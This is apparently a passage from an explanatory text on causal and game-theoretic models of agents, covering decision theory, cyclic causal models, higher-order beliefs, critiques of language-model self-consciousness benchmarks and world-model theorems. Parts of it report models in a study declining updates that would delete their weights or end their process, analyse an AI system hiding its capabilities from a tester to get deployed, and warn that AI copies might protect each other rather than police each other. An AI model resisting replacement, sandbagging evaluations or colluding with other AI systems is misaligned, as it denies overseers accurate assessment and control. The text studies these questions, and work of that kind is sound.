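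Two further problems separate the theories. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box if they predict that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An evidential agent takes both boxes, because it can already see the contents and its choice gives no further evidence about them. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent and a copy with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

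In the second problem, "intervening on the rule" can mean two things. In a physical intervention, we change the program in one machine and leave its twin alone. In a logical intervention, we suppose that the shared source code had produced a different rule wherever it runs, so the twin changes too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the theory's variable as a logical fact about how the agent's decision function behaves, not a physical fact about what its body does.

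MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. A theory can be evidential, causal (with physical interventions) or functional (with logical ones). It can also be updateful, choosing an action based on what the agent has observed, or updateless, choosing a whole decision rule as if the agent had observed nothing yet. The standard evidential and causal theories are updateful, and standard functional decision theory is updateless.

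| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The usual argument against causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls it the modern academic standard but says it recommends low-scoring actions in a broad class of problems like Newcomb's. The same argument applies to evidential decision theory in Transparent Newcomb, where an agent that takes both boxes can expect $11,000. If it could commit beforehand to taking only the second box when that box is full, it could expect $990,010, counting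 the $1,000 it would still collect if it found the box empty.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that the reward is already fixed when the agent chooses. In Transparent Newcomb, under functional decision theory, an agent that can already see the million should still leave the $1,000, although leaving it causes nothing good by then. Causal decision theory also has the clearest connection to experiments. One could estimate its quantities by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For updateless causal decision theory, one would randomly assign rules instead, before the prediction.

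Evidential decision theory requires only observations of what similar agents chose and what outcomes they received, but it can lead an agent to treat a mere correlation as a reason to act. In the standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that an agent lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. Philosophers disagree about whether this problem is well defined, because an agent that already knows how much it wants to smoke may learn nothing more about its genes from its choice.

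Functional theory does well on all three problems in the table, but nobody can yet say how an agent would discover the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs no account of logical causation.

The choice is easier for someone designing an AI system than for an agent already standing in front of the boxes, because the designer sets the rule before anyone makes a prediction. The difference between $990,000 and $11,000 is therefore the actual effect of the design. As in the job market, where a secret order to attend university had different effects from an announced one, the effect depends on whether others can respond to the change.

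MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such problems more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect their code. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to police each other, assuming that each will gain by exposing the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason like the cooperating twins might protect each other instead.

### When the dependence runs in a circle

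In MacDermott and colleagues' version of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor predicts how the agent would respond to a full box, which is a fact about its rule. Suppose instead that an infallible predictor fills the box exactly when the agent will in fact take one box. The contents now depend on the decision, while the decision depends on the contents. How many outcomes are consistent depends on the agent's rule:

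| Agent's rule | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|
| Always take one box | Box full, agent takes one |
| Take one box only if it is full | Box full, agent takes one; or box empty, agent takes both |
| Take one box only if it is empty | None |

An agent with the last rule would falsify any prediction. The original version avoids this because the predictor works out that the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, and so leaves the box empty. The agent then takes the empty box, which is foolish but doesn't contradict the prediction.

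Ordinary games produce the same three cases. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player must commit to one side, the first player's best response is to match the second, and the second's is to differ from the first, so no pair of choices is a solution. In a coordination game, two friends want to meet at either the café or the park. Each does best by going where the other goes, so there are two solutions. If one friend would go to the café whatever the other did, the only solution is for both to go there.

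If the players can randomise, matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, so any policy is a best response. The coordination game gains a third equilibrium, in which both friends toss a coin and meet half the time.

SCMs with cycles have the same difficulty. Without cycles, one can solve the equations in order, and each setting of the noise terms gives exactly one result. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that with cycles there may be no solution, or several with different probability distributions. An intervention can also create or remove a solution. In matching pennies without randomisation, forcing the first player to show heads creates a solution, because the second player then shows tails. In the coordination game,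 changing the second friend's goal from meeting the first friend to avoiding them removes both solutions.

To get one definite answer to every causal question, a modeller therefore needs the equations to have exactly one solution for each setting of the noise, and to keep that property under every intervention of interest. One sufficient condition is that the mechanisms are contractive, which means that differences shrink each time one applies the equations. Suppose two people in a noisy room each speak at a loudness of 1 plus half the other's:

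x = 1 + 0.5y and y = 1 + 0.5x.

The only solution is x = y = 2. If both start from silence, their loudness goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, halving the distance to 2 each time. If the first person becomes more sensitive, so that x = 1 + 2y, substituting for y gives x = x + 3. This has no solution, and the two get louder without limit. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for learning cyclic causal graphs from data, therefore assumes contractive mechanisms, which guarantee a unique solution. It also assumes that mechanisms stay contractive after interventions, since changing how strongly a variable responds can remove that guarantee.

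The example treats the equations as rules for updating each variable over time. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes this as one natural reading of a cyclic model, in which the solutions are the states where the process stops changing. But the process may never reach a solution, even when one exists. If one friend starts at the café and the other at the park, and each keeps going where the other was last time, they will swap places forever. When the steps matter, it is safer to model each step separately, which also removes the cycle.

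Contraction often fails in games. In matching pennies, for example, the best response reverses when the opponent's policy changes from 49% heads to 51%. Hammond and colleagues therefore accept a set of answers, whereas *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) builds a rule for selecting an equilibrium into the model, much as settable systems do.

### Models of other agents' models

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents that may be wrong about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. Higher-order beliefs are beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

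In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system is honest about its capabilities, which are high with a probability of 10% and otherwise low. The system displays either high or low capabilities. The human sees both the display and the truth, and decides whether to deploy the system. The system wrongly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only the display. The payoffs are:

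| | Actual game | Game the AI system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Human deploys | 1 if the display is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |
| Human doesn't deploy | 0 | 0 |
| AI system | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In the game it believes in, the system does well by always displaying low capabilities. It expects the human to deploy it every time, because they would learn nothing from the display and deploying would still be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to them. In the actual game, the human can tell when capabilities are high despite the display, and then refuses to deploy. The system gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, whereas honesty would have earned it 1. Its policy is therefore a mistake in the actual game, and explaining the mistake requires representing the game the system believes in.

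Foxabbott and colleagues represent this with *subjective models*. Each consists of a game and, for every agent, a probability distribution over subjective models. Here, two are enough:

- *Model H* contains the actual game. The human is certain of model H, and the AI system is certain of model A.
- *Model A* contains the capability test. Both agents are certain of model A.

Following these references gives beliefs of any depth. The human correctly believes that the system believes in the capability test. The system believes that the human believes in it too, that the human believes that the system does, and so on. Two finite descriptions are enough for all these beliefs because a belief inside model A refers back to model A. This reference doesn't create a causal loop, since no event causes itself.

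Game theorists usually derive differing beliefs from a common prior, a shared starting distribution that each agent updates on its private information, but no common prior could produce the beliefs in this example. The AI system gives model H zero probability in either model, so a common prior would also have to assign it zero probability, and then no information could make the human certain of model H. The earlier test-or-deployment cue example is much simpler, because a system that knew the 50% and 90% figures would be uncertain about its situation without being wrong about the set-up.

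When agents disagree about the game, a Nash equilibrium requires each agent's policy to be a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under three fairly ordinary conditions: there are finitely many subjective models, every variable has finitely many values, and each agent remembers what it knew and did at its earlier decisions.

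Foxabbott and colleagues themselves object that these equilibria allow too much. A policy must specify what the human would do in the capability test. The human is certain that this game isn't taking place, so any behaviour in it, even random behaviour, counts as a best response. One equilibrium therefore combines a system that always displays low capabilities with a human who would deploy at random in the capability test. But the system believes that the human is rational and takes the capability test to be real, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour.

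Their alternative stops the hierarchy at a finite depth and works upwards from the bottom:

1. The AI system assumes that the human expects an honest display. In the capability test, the human's best response would be to deploy only if the display is low.
2. The system's best response to that is always to display low capabilities.
3. The human correctly anticipates this and, seeing the true capabilities, deploys only if the display is honest.

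Every agent now responds rationally to what it believes about the others, and no level depends on a later one, so there is no circular dependence. However, the result depends on the assumption made at the lowest level. Suppose the system assumed instead that the human expects a random display. The human would then ignore the display and always deploy, since this is worth 0.4. The system would gain nothing by hiding its capabilities, and might as well be honest. Predicting what a real system would do in such a test therefore requires evidence about what it thinks the testers expect of it, as well as whether it recognises the test.

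## What have causal tests of self-consciousness in language models found?

Situational awareness is one of ten concepts that Chen and colleagues defined with structural causal games and then tested in language models. They group the concepts using a distinction between global availability and self-monitoring, which comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues. Information is globally available if a system can use it for many purposes. For example, a driver who sees a red light can brake, remember the light and tell a passenger about it. Self-monitoring is a system's ability to assess its own processing, for instance by noticing that it is unsure. Dehaene and his colleagues hold that a system can have either without the other. Chen and colleagues count a model as self-conscious, in a functional sense, if it has both.

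| Concept | Definition | What the test questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Global availability** | | |
| Situational awareness | The agent decides as it would if told its situation | Facts about language models, and what suits a system in that position |
| Sequential planning | Each decision leads to the next subgoal, and the agent reaches its goal | Whether a given plan is valid |
| Belief | The agent responds to a statement and acts as if it had observed that the statement is true | What a character in a conversation believes |
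| Intention | The agent would abandon its policy if an alternative at least as good also produced the outcome | Why a customer bought two products |
| **Self-monitoring** | | |
| Deception | The agent intentionally causes another to believe a falsehood that it doesn't believe itself | Which of two answers is true |
| Known knowns | The agent decides correctly and consistently, however a statement is worded | The same factual question in several wordings |
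| Known unknowns | The agent takes a cautious option, worth less than a right answer and more than a wrong one | Whether the model knows the answer to an unanswerable question |
| Self-reflection | The agent works out a better decision that it would have made if the cause of its decision had been different | What a character would believe after hearing a whole conversation |
| Self-improvement | The agent foresees a cause that hasn't occurred yet and decides better as a result | Which plan would work after another has failed |
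| Harm | The decision has a worse effect than not making it would have had | Hazardous facts about biology, chemistry and computer security |

The two right-hand columns often describe different things. Some of the definitions also have problems that show up when one works through the formulas.

### What the formulas allow

For situational awareness, let π be the policies of all the agents, e the values of the noise terms and s the agent's situation. The agent is aware of s if

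D(π, e) = D_told(π_s, e).

The left side is the agent's actual decision. The right side is the decision it would have made if somebody had told it s. A system that ignores its situation even when told about it satisfies this equation, because it does the same thing in both cases. Take three invented systems that are in a test:

| System | Not told | Told it is in a test | Told it is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
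| Always careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| Recognises tests | Careful | Careful | Careless |
| Depends on being told | Careless | Careful | Careless |

The first two systems meet the condition, although only the second has recognised anything. Chen and colleagues say that a situation can't affect the decisions of an agent that is unaware of it, but their definition doesn't require the situation to affect decisions. It applies to a situation "of which i is aware", and so assumes what it is supposed to establish.

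The definition of belief that Chen and colleagues took from Ward and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the agent to respond to the statement. The same requirement would help here. The system would have to make a different decision when told it is being tested than when told it is deployed. The experimenter would also have to repeat the comparison in deployment. Otherwise, a system that is careful unless someone tells it that it is deployed would pass by luck.

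The formula for known unknowns compares three policies:

E[U | right answer] > E[U | cautious answer] > E[U | wrong answer].

If a right answer is worth 1, "I do not know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −1, this condition holds whatever the agent does, because it describes only the payoffs. The verbal version of the definition adds that the agent's own decision must have an intermediate utility. But an agent that tosses a coin between a right and a wrong answer also has an expected utility of 0, and so does one that knows the answer and withholds it. A better definition would require the agent to answer "I do not know" if and only if it lacks the information.

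For self-reflection, suppose that an agent made decision d because of cause c and received utility U. Had the cause been c* instead, it might have made decision d* and received U*. The condition is

P(D would have been d* under c* | d, c) × (U* − U) > 0.

A thermostat with a faulty sensor can satisfy this definition. The sensor reads 20°C in a cold room, so the thermostat leaves the heating off, for a utility of 0. If the sensor had read 10°C, the thermostat would certainly have turned the heating on, for a utility of 1. The product is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The formula requires only that a better decision exist, although the verbal definition also requires the agent to work it out.

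The formula for harm is the same as the one for self-reflection, except that the product must be less than 0. A probability can't be negative, so U* must be lower than U, meaning the agent would have done worse otherwise. Yet Chen and colleagues explain harm as a case where the agent would have done better without the decision. By the formula, a driver who brakes in time to avoid a crash has caused harm. Reversing the sign would fix this but make the two formulas identical. The formula also includes only the agent's own utility, whereas an example in the paper's appendix involves harm to somebody else.

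It is also unclear why harm belongs under self-monitoring. Chen and colleagues argue that a system that can recognise its errors can avoid hurting others. Their argument links self-monitoring to avoiding harm, but a system can cause harm without monitoring anything.

### Scores on the ten concepts

Chen and colleagues adapted existing benchmarks into 11,097 questions with two options each, so they used 50%, the score expected from guessing, as the baseline. They tested ten models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 26.5 points above the baseline, followed by GPT-4o at 22.6 and o1-preview at 22.4. Six of the ten models averaged less than 70%. All ten did well on intention, and the two o1 models did clearly better than the others on sequential planning.

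On known unknowns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.3% and the lowest model 23.4%. One question gives the number of pounds of paper Vanessa and her friends recycled and the points they earned per pound, then asks how long it took them. The model has to say whether it knows the answer. The lowest-scoring model claimed to know most of the time, which is a real failing. A high score is harder to interpret, because every question in the set is unanswerable and a model that always chose "I do not know" would score 100%. A model that chose it for 80% of all questions, answerable or not, would get the same score as one that chose it for 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, though only the second can tell the two kinds apart.

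Scores on known knowns fell below 50%, but this doesn't necessarily indicate ignorance. The task requires a model to stay accurate across as many as ten rewordings of a question. If a model gets credit only when it answers every version correctly, guessing would succeed on a question with ten versions about 0.1% of the time, rather than 50%. Even a model that answers each version correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

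This test still comes closest to its definition, because it varies the wording, which the definition names, and checks whether the decision changes. But other things vary too. In an example about the producer of the film *Kaaki Sattai*, each version of the question pairs the right name with a different wrong one, so a model may change its answer because of the new alternative rather than the new wording.

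Most of the other tests measure accuracy without changing the relevant cause. In one question for intention, a customer buys two card holders that block radio signals, and the model has to choose whether the customer probably bought them to block radio signals or to block noise. This tests whether the model understands shoppers. Similarly, the questions for belief test whether the model can tell what a character believes after leaving a conversation and coming back. Testing the model's own intention would require an experiment like the one Ward and colleagues ran with GPT-4 and the ambulance.

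The questions for deception come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. In one, the model has to say whether kombucha can extend life by decades or no drink can. A wrong answer could be an honest mistake, like that of the robot with the broken rain sensor, and the question involves nobody the model has a reason to mislead. False answers also lower the model's score, which is the opposite of what a test of deceptive ability should do. On the questions for harm, a model scores higher by knowing more hazardous facts. The overall average therefore rises with both truthfulness and dangerous knowledge, and it doesn't measure whether the model deceived or harmed anyone.

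The questions also do not test global availability as such, because each calls for a single answer. A direct test would give a model one piece of information and check that it could recall it, act on it and report it. For self-reflection, one could ask a model what it would have decided if a particular part of the prompt had been different, then change that part and run the model again. In the benchmark, the model is instead asked about someone else, such as what a latecomer named Fernando would believe if he had been there from the beginning.

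### Inside the models

In the second stage, Chen and colleagues looked for the concepts in four models' activations, the numerical values inside a network as it processes an input. For each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the activations. They trained each probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, the probes for most concepts did best in layers 10 to 16 and worse in later layers. Sequential planning was about equally detectable in all layers. The four models showed similar patterns.

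However, the probes learned to distinguish a question followed by a correct answer from the same question followed by an incorrect one. A successful probe for intention therefore shows that the activations carry information about which explanation of a purchase is right, not that the model represents its own intentions. On known unknowns, the correct answer is always "I do not know", so a probe could succeed just by recognising those words if they appear in the prompt. The information a probe finds also may not affect the model's answers.

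The third stage tested such effects by intervention. One method added the vector

α × (average activation for correct answers − average activation for incorrect answers)

to the activations of selected heads, and another used a direction taken from the probe. Chen and colleagues applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with strengths (α) from 5 to 35, on belief, intention, known unknowns and sequential planning. Weak steering sometimes helped on known unknowns. Strengths of 15 or more often lowered accuracy severely, and the largest model was the most stable.

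Under steering, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on belief and intention sometimes fell to zero. A model that had only lost the relevant information would get about half of the questions right by guessing, so Mistral-Nemo was probably either systematically choosing the wrong option or no longer giving answers in the required form, which the scoring counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues think steering mostly failed to help because the models represented the concepts too weakly. Another possible explanation is that the directions have little to do with how the models choose answers. Steering equally hard in random directions would show how much of the drop in accuracy was specific to the chosen directions.

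Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further), once on belief and once on sequential planning. They used 80% of the 670 belief examples and 1,700 planning examples for training. Accuracy rose on both concepts, and the probes became more accurate in layers 30 to 32. The training questions differed from the test questions but came from the same benchmarks and had the same format. Practice at judging deliveries by truck and aeroplane would therefore improve the planning score whether or not the model became better at planning its own actions.

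Chen and colleagues published a revised version in July 2025. They kept the main results and the definitions, including the sign in the formula for harm. They relabelled a chart of the models' "self-consciousness level" as "performance", which is more accurate. They added that the study relies on a single theory, and that it has no human comparison because people can't answer 11,000 questions each and a smaller study might be biased. They also wrote that a model meeting all the requirements would show behaviour suggestive of self-consciousness.

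In the revision, Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that a system could behave this way without experiencing anything, like the imaginary beings that philosophers call zombies. They argue that language models differ from zombies in having linguistic ability and some general intelligence. This doesn't answer the objection, because philosophers usually define a zombie as behaving exactly like a conscious person, which includes talking and solving problems.

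### Changing what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, change a model's information about itself and measure what happens to its choices. They trained separate copies of five models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, to identify with one of five things:

- *Weights*: a particular set of trained parameters
- *Instance*: one running process and its current context
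- *Family*: the whole series of related models
- *Goal*: the outcome the model is working towards
- *Preference*: the model's stable preferences

The training data for each conception consisted of 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is, what would count as the same model and when it would end. A model trained on the weights conception, for example, learned that it ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere. The answers did not mention wanting to survive, and another language model checked them for preferences, intentions and value judgements.

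Hao and Ho then presented the models with proposals that would each end one of the five things. In one, the model checks records and can approve or decline an update that would replace its parameters with new ones that work equally well and delete every copy of the old ones. The table shows how often the five models declined on average, with each conception's own referent in bold.

| Training | Parameters | Running process | Model series | Goal | Preferences |
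|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
| Weights | **71%** | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Instance | 59% | **62%** | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Family | 5% | 3% | **82%** | 33% | 41% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 38% | **69%** | 64% |
| Preference | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | **91%** |

Compared with no training, resistance to ending the model's own referent changed by +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points, in row order. The text of Hao and Ho gives increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points over the untrained models. These figures don't match the paper's own model-by-model results, but they are close to the differences between each conception and the average of the other four.

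There is good evidence that training increased resistance for weights, instance and family, but not for goal and preference. Resistance for preference had almost no room to rise, because untrained models already declined 97% of the time. The average for goal is sensitive to gpt-oss, whose untrained version reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts. Without gpt-oss, resistance for goal rose by about 16 points.

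Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 results for things that a model hadn't learned to identify with, and the average change was −14 points. This counts against a general increase in self-protection, but it also contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that attitudes to other changes stayed much the same. Family training lowered resistance to deleting the parameters by 48 points, presumably because the series would survive. Instance training had a less selective effect, raising resistance to ending the series by 33 points and to changing the goal by 16.

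Comparing the trained versions with each other has an advantage over comparing them with untrained models. Every version had the same amount of training in the same format, so differences between them come from the content of the training answers or from chance, which could matter because Hao and Ho trained each version only once. But the other conceptions aren't a neutral baseline. The 47-point gap on parameters reflects both higher resistance in models trained to identify with their weights and lower resistance in models trained to identify with something else. A version trained on equally many statements about an unrelated subject would help separate the two effects.

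The models' choices also depended on whether their referent would survive elsewhere. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a deployment, deleting its parameters and transferring its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one. The two proposals differed only in the replacement. Weights models approved 74% of transfers to an identical deployment and 18% of transfers to an unrelated one, whereas untrained models approved 47% and 58%. Instance models, whose process would end either way, approved only 11% and 5%.

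The weights, family, goal and preference models also approved an unnecessary copy of themselves more often, on average 42% to 53% of the time compared with 15% before training. Gemma was an exception, approving 69% of the time before training and 3% to 12% after.

The manipulation shows that statements about what a model is can change its answers about what it would approve, but it doesn't show how. Training might have created an internal representation of the self that the model uses when it decides. Or the model might have learned to associate the word "end" with bad things, because that is what the word usually describes in its training text. All the scenarios were hypothetical, and no model could act on its answer.

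One comparison suggests that some of the choices weren't specifically about the self. Hao and Ho asked the models to configure a successor that could keep or lose the attribute they identified with. Family, goal and preference models kept it at least 94% of the time on average. Three of the five models also configured the successor of an unrelated deployment. Across those three conceptions, they kept the attribute 95% of the time for their own successor and 87% of the time for the unrelated one. They may therefore have learned mostly that any deployment's successor should keep that attribute.

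## What can be inferred from behaviour about an agent's model of the world?

An agent's choices can also be evidence of what it has learned about its environment. An agent's world model is the information it holds about how its environment responds to actions and changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps choosing well across a large enough set of changes to that environment.

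### Recovering a model from one choice

In an invented example, an agent decides each morning whether a lorry should take the valley road or the hill road. The valley road is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is flooded, and the hill road is always worth 6. It rains on half the nights. The valley floods after 80% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones, but the agent sees neither the rain nor the flood before it chooses.

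The valley road is better only if the chance of a flood is below 40%. Normally the chance is 50%, so the valley road has an expected utility of 5 and the agent should choose the hill road. Regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. An agent that chose the valley road would have a regret of 1.

The theorem covers changes that replace a variable's value using a rule that depends only on that value. For example, a change might force rain, prevent it, or swap rainy and dry nights. Several changes can happen together, or one can be chosen at random. The agent's options and utilities stay the same. The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise under the new conditions.

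Knowing the correlation between rain and floods isn't enough to keep regret low. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that floods cause rain. It could still predict the usual records perfectly: rain and a flood on 40% of nights, neither on 40%, only rain on 10%, and only a flood on 10%. But if somebody prevents the rain, this agent expects the chance of a flood to stay at 50%, so it chooses the hill road. The true chance has fallen to 20%, which makes the valley road worth 8, so the agent's regret is 2.

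An observer who knows the utilities but none of the probabilities can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent with no regret:

1. Force rain. The agent chooses the hill road.
2. Find a condition in which it chooses differently. If somebody forces rain but keeps the valley clear, it chooses the valley road.
3. Let a lottery pick the first condition with probability q and the second otherwise. If p is the chance that forced rain causes a flood, the valley road is worth 10 − 10qp.
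4. Vary q until the agent switches roads. It does so at q = 0.5, where both roads must be worth 6. So 10 − 5p = 6, and p = 0.8.

The observer can repeat this with other conditions:

| Condition with probability q | Condition otherwise | Agent switches at | Inferred chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forced | Rain forced, valley kept clear | q = 0.50 | 80% |
| Rain prevented | Rain prevented, valley flooded | q = 0.75 | 20% |
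| No change | Valley kept clear | q = 0.80 | 50% |

The first two rows show that rain affects flooding, and all three imply that it rains on half of all nights. The observer has recovered the whole model without seeing any rain or floods. The general proof does the same for larger models, starting with the variables that affect utility directly and working backwards through their causes.

If the agent makes small mistakes, the recovered model is less exact. For example, if its regret can be as high as 0.5, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56 in the first row. The observer could then conclude only that the chance of a flood is between 71% and 91%. The observer could still tell that rain matters, but could miss a weaker effect. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct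 causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the other variables on which the agent's utility depends, just as the lorry's route doesn't affect the weather. It also assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances. Even then there are exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of payoffs but not their average, though these require exact numerical coincidences.

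The theorem also implies that no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these changes if the training data don't determine whether rain causes floods or floods cause rain.

### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. For agents that can pursue many goals over several steps, its theorem counts against Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model.

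The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the observer's estimate. Then

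|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.068. Raising the failure rate to 50% increases this limit to 0.092, while keeping it at 10% and raising the depth to 1,001 reduces the limit to 0.022. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if its limited success extends to very long goals.

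A robot pushing a sticky door illustrates how the extraction works. Each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, which then closes again. An observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a blue button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it more than k times.

The robot's first button press shows which alternative it is aiming for, so the observer needs only that press for each k, and the robot never has to push the door. With ten pushes and k = 2, a perfect robot presses red, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%. At k = 3 it presses blue, because the chance of at most three is 65%. To estimate the chance that a push opens the door, the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from the k at which the robot switches to blue and divides by the number of pushes, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 25%. With 50 pushes, the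 robot switches at k = 15 and the estimate is 29%. A robot with a failure rate of 50% might switch at k = 2, 3 or 4 with ten pushes, so the estimate could be 15%, 25% or 35%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and gave them goals of various depths, up to 600. At the greatest depth, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still worked well on average.

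However, these agents had explicit world models and used them to plan. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without one would acquire one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically leaves an error of about 0.03.

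An agent that cares only about the next step, by contrast, can choose perfectly without knowing how likely each outcome is. Suppose one button opens a door 30% of the time and another 20%. An agent with a single attempt needs to know only which button is better, and it would choose the same one if the probabilities were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot use even perfect choices of this kind to put limits on any individual probability. The choices do show which of two actions is at least as good, so a short-sighted agent may still have to learn comparisons.

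Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many changes to the environment. An agent that can predict tomorrow's rain and flooding from today's conditions and its own actions can plan for any goal involving them. It doesn't need to know whether tomorrow's rain will cause tomorrow's flooding, unless somebody might interfere with the rain.

### Random choices and hidden facts

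The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can observe everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. If the agent chooses at random, its failure rate must be below 50%. In the door example, a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would succeed half of the time, and so always at least half as often as a perfect robot, but we could infer nothing from its choice. The guarantee is also weaker. With 50 pushes, a 30% chance of opening and a failure rate of 10%, the error limit rises from 0.068 to 0.113. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than the original theorem requires.

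*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several selection theorems, which derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs. The theorems require low regret only on average over a set of tests, so an agent may do badly on some of them. In each test, the agent bets on what it will observe after a certain series of actions.

Yes-or-no bets may not reveal an agent's probability estimates, even if it always bets correctly, because it should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between a prize if the event happens and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance of winning at which the agent starts to prefer the lottery reveals its estimate of the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in this estimate is at most 5 percentage points. If the agent's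 choices reduce its success by an average of 1% of what is possible, that limit rises to 15 points.

When an agent can't see everything, it also needs a memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is unlocked 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. A robot that forgets which corridor it entered has to make the same bet about the door in both. It wins half of its bets on average, whereas a robot that remembers wins 90%. To achieve low regret, an agent therefore has to remember the distinctions that the tests depend on, but it doesn't need to remember any others.

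Nayebi compares variables that track lasting changes in circumstances to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that agents feel anything. The theorem requires much less than the comparison suggests, and a heating controller that stored whether it was summer or winter could meet the requirement.

None of this shows what an agent thinks would have happened in a particular case. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action tends to cause is generally not enough to determine counterfactuals. Similarly, the experiments on reasoning length couldn't show whether a particular wrong answer would have been right if the reasoning had been longer or shorter.

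### Why familiar behaviour may not predict new behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict after watching an agent in only one environment. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in that environment. They also assume that it chooses whatever is best according to its own world model.

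In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Under normal conditions, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Overall, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the AI chooses A.

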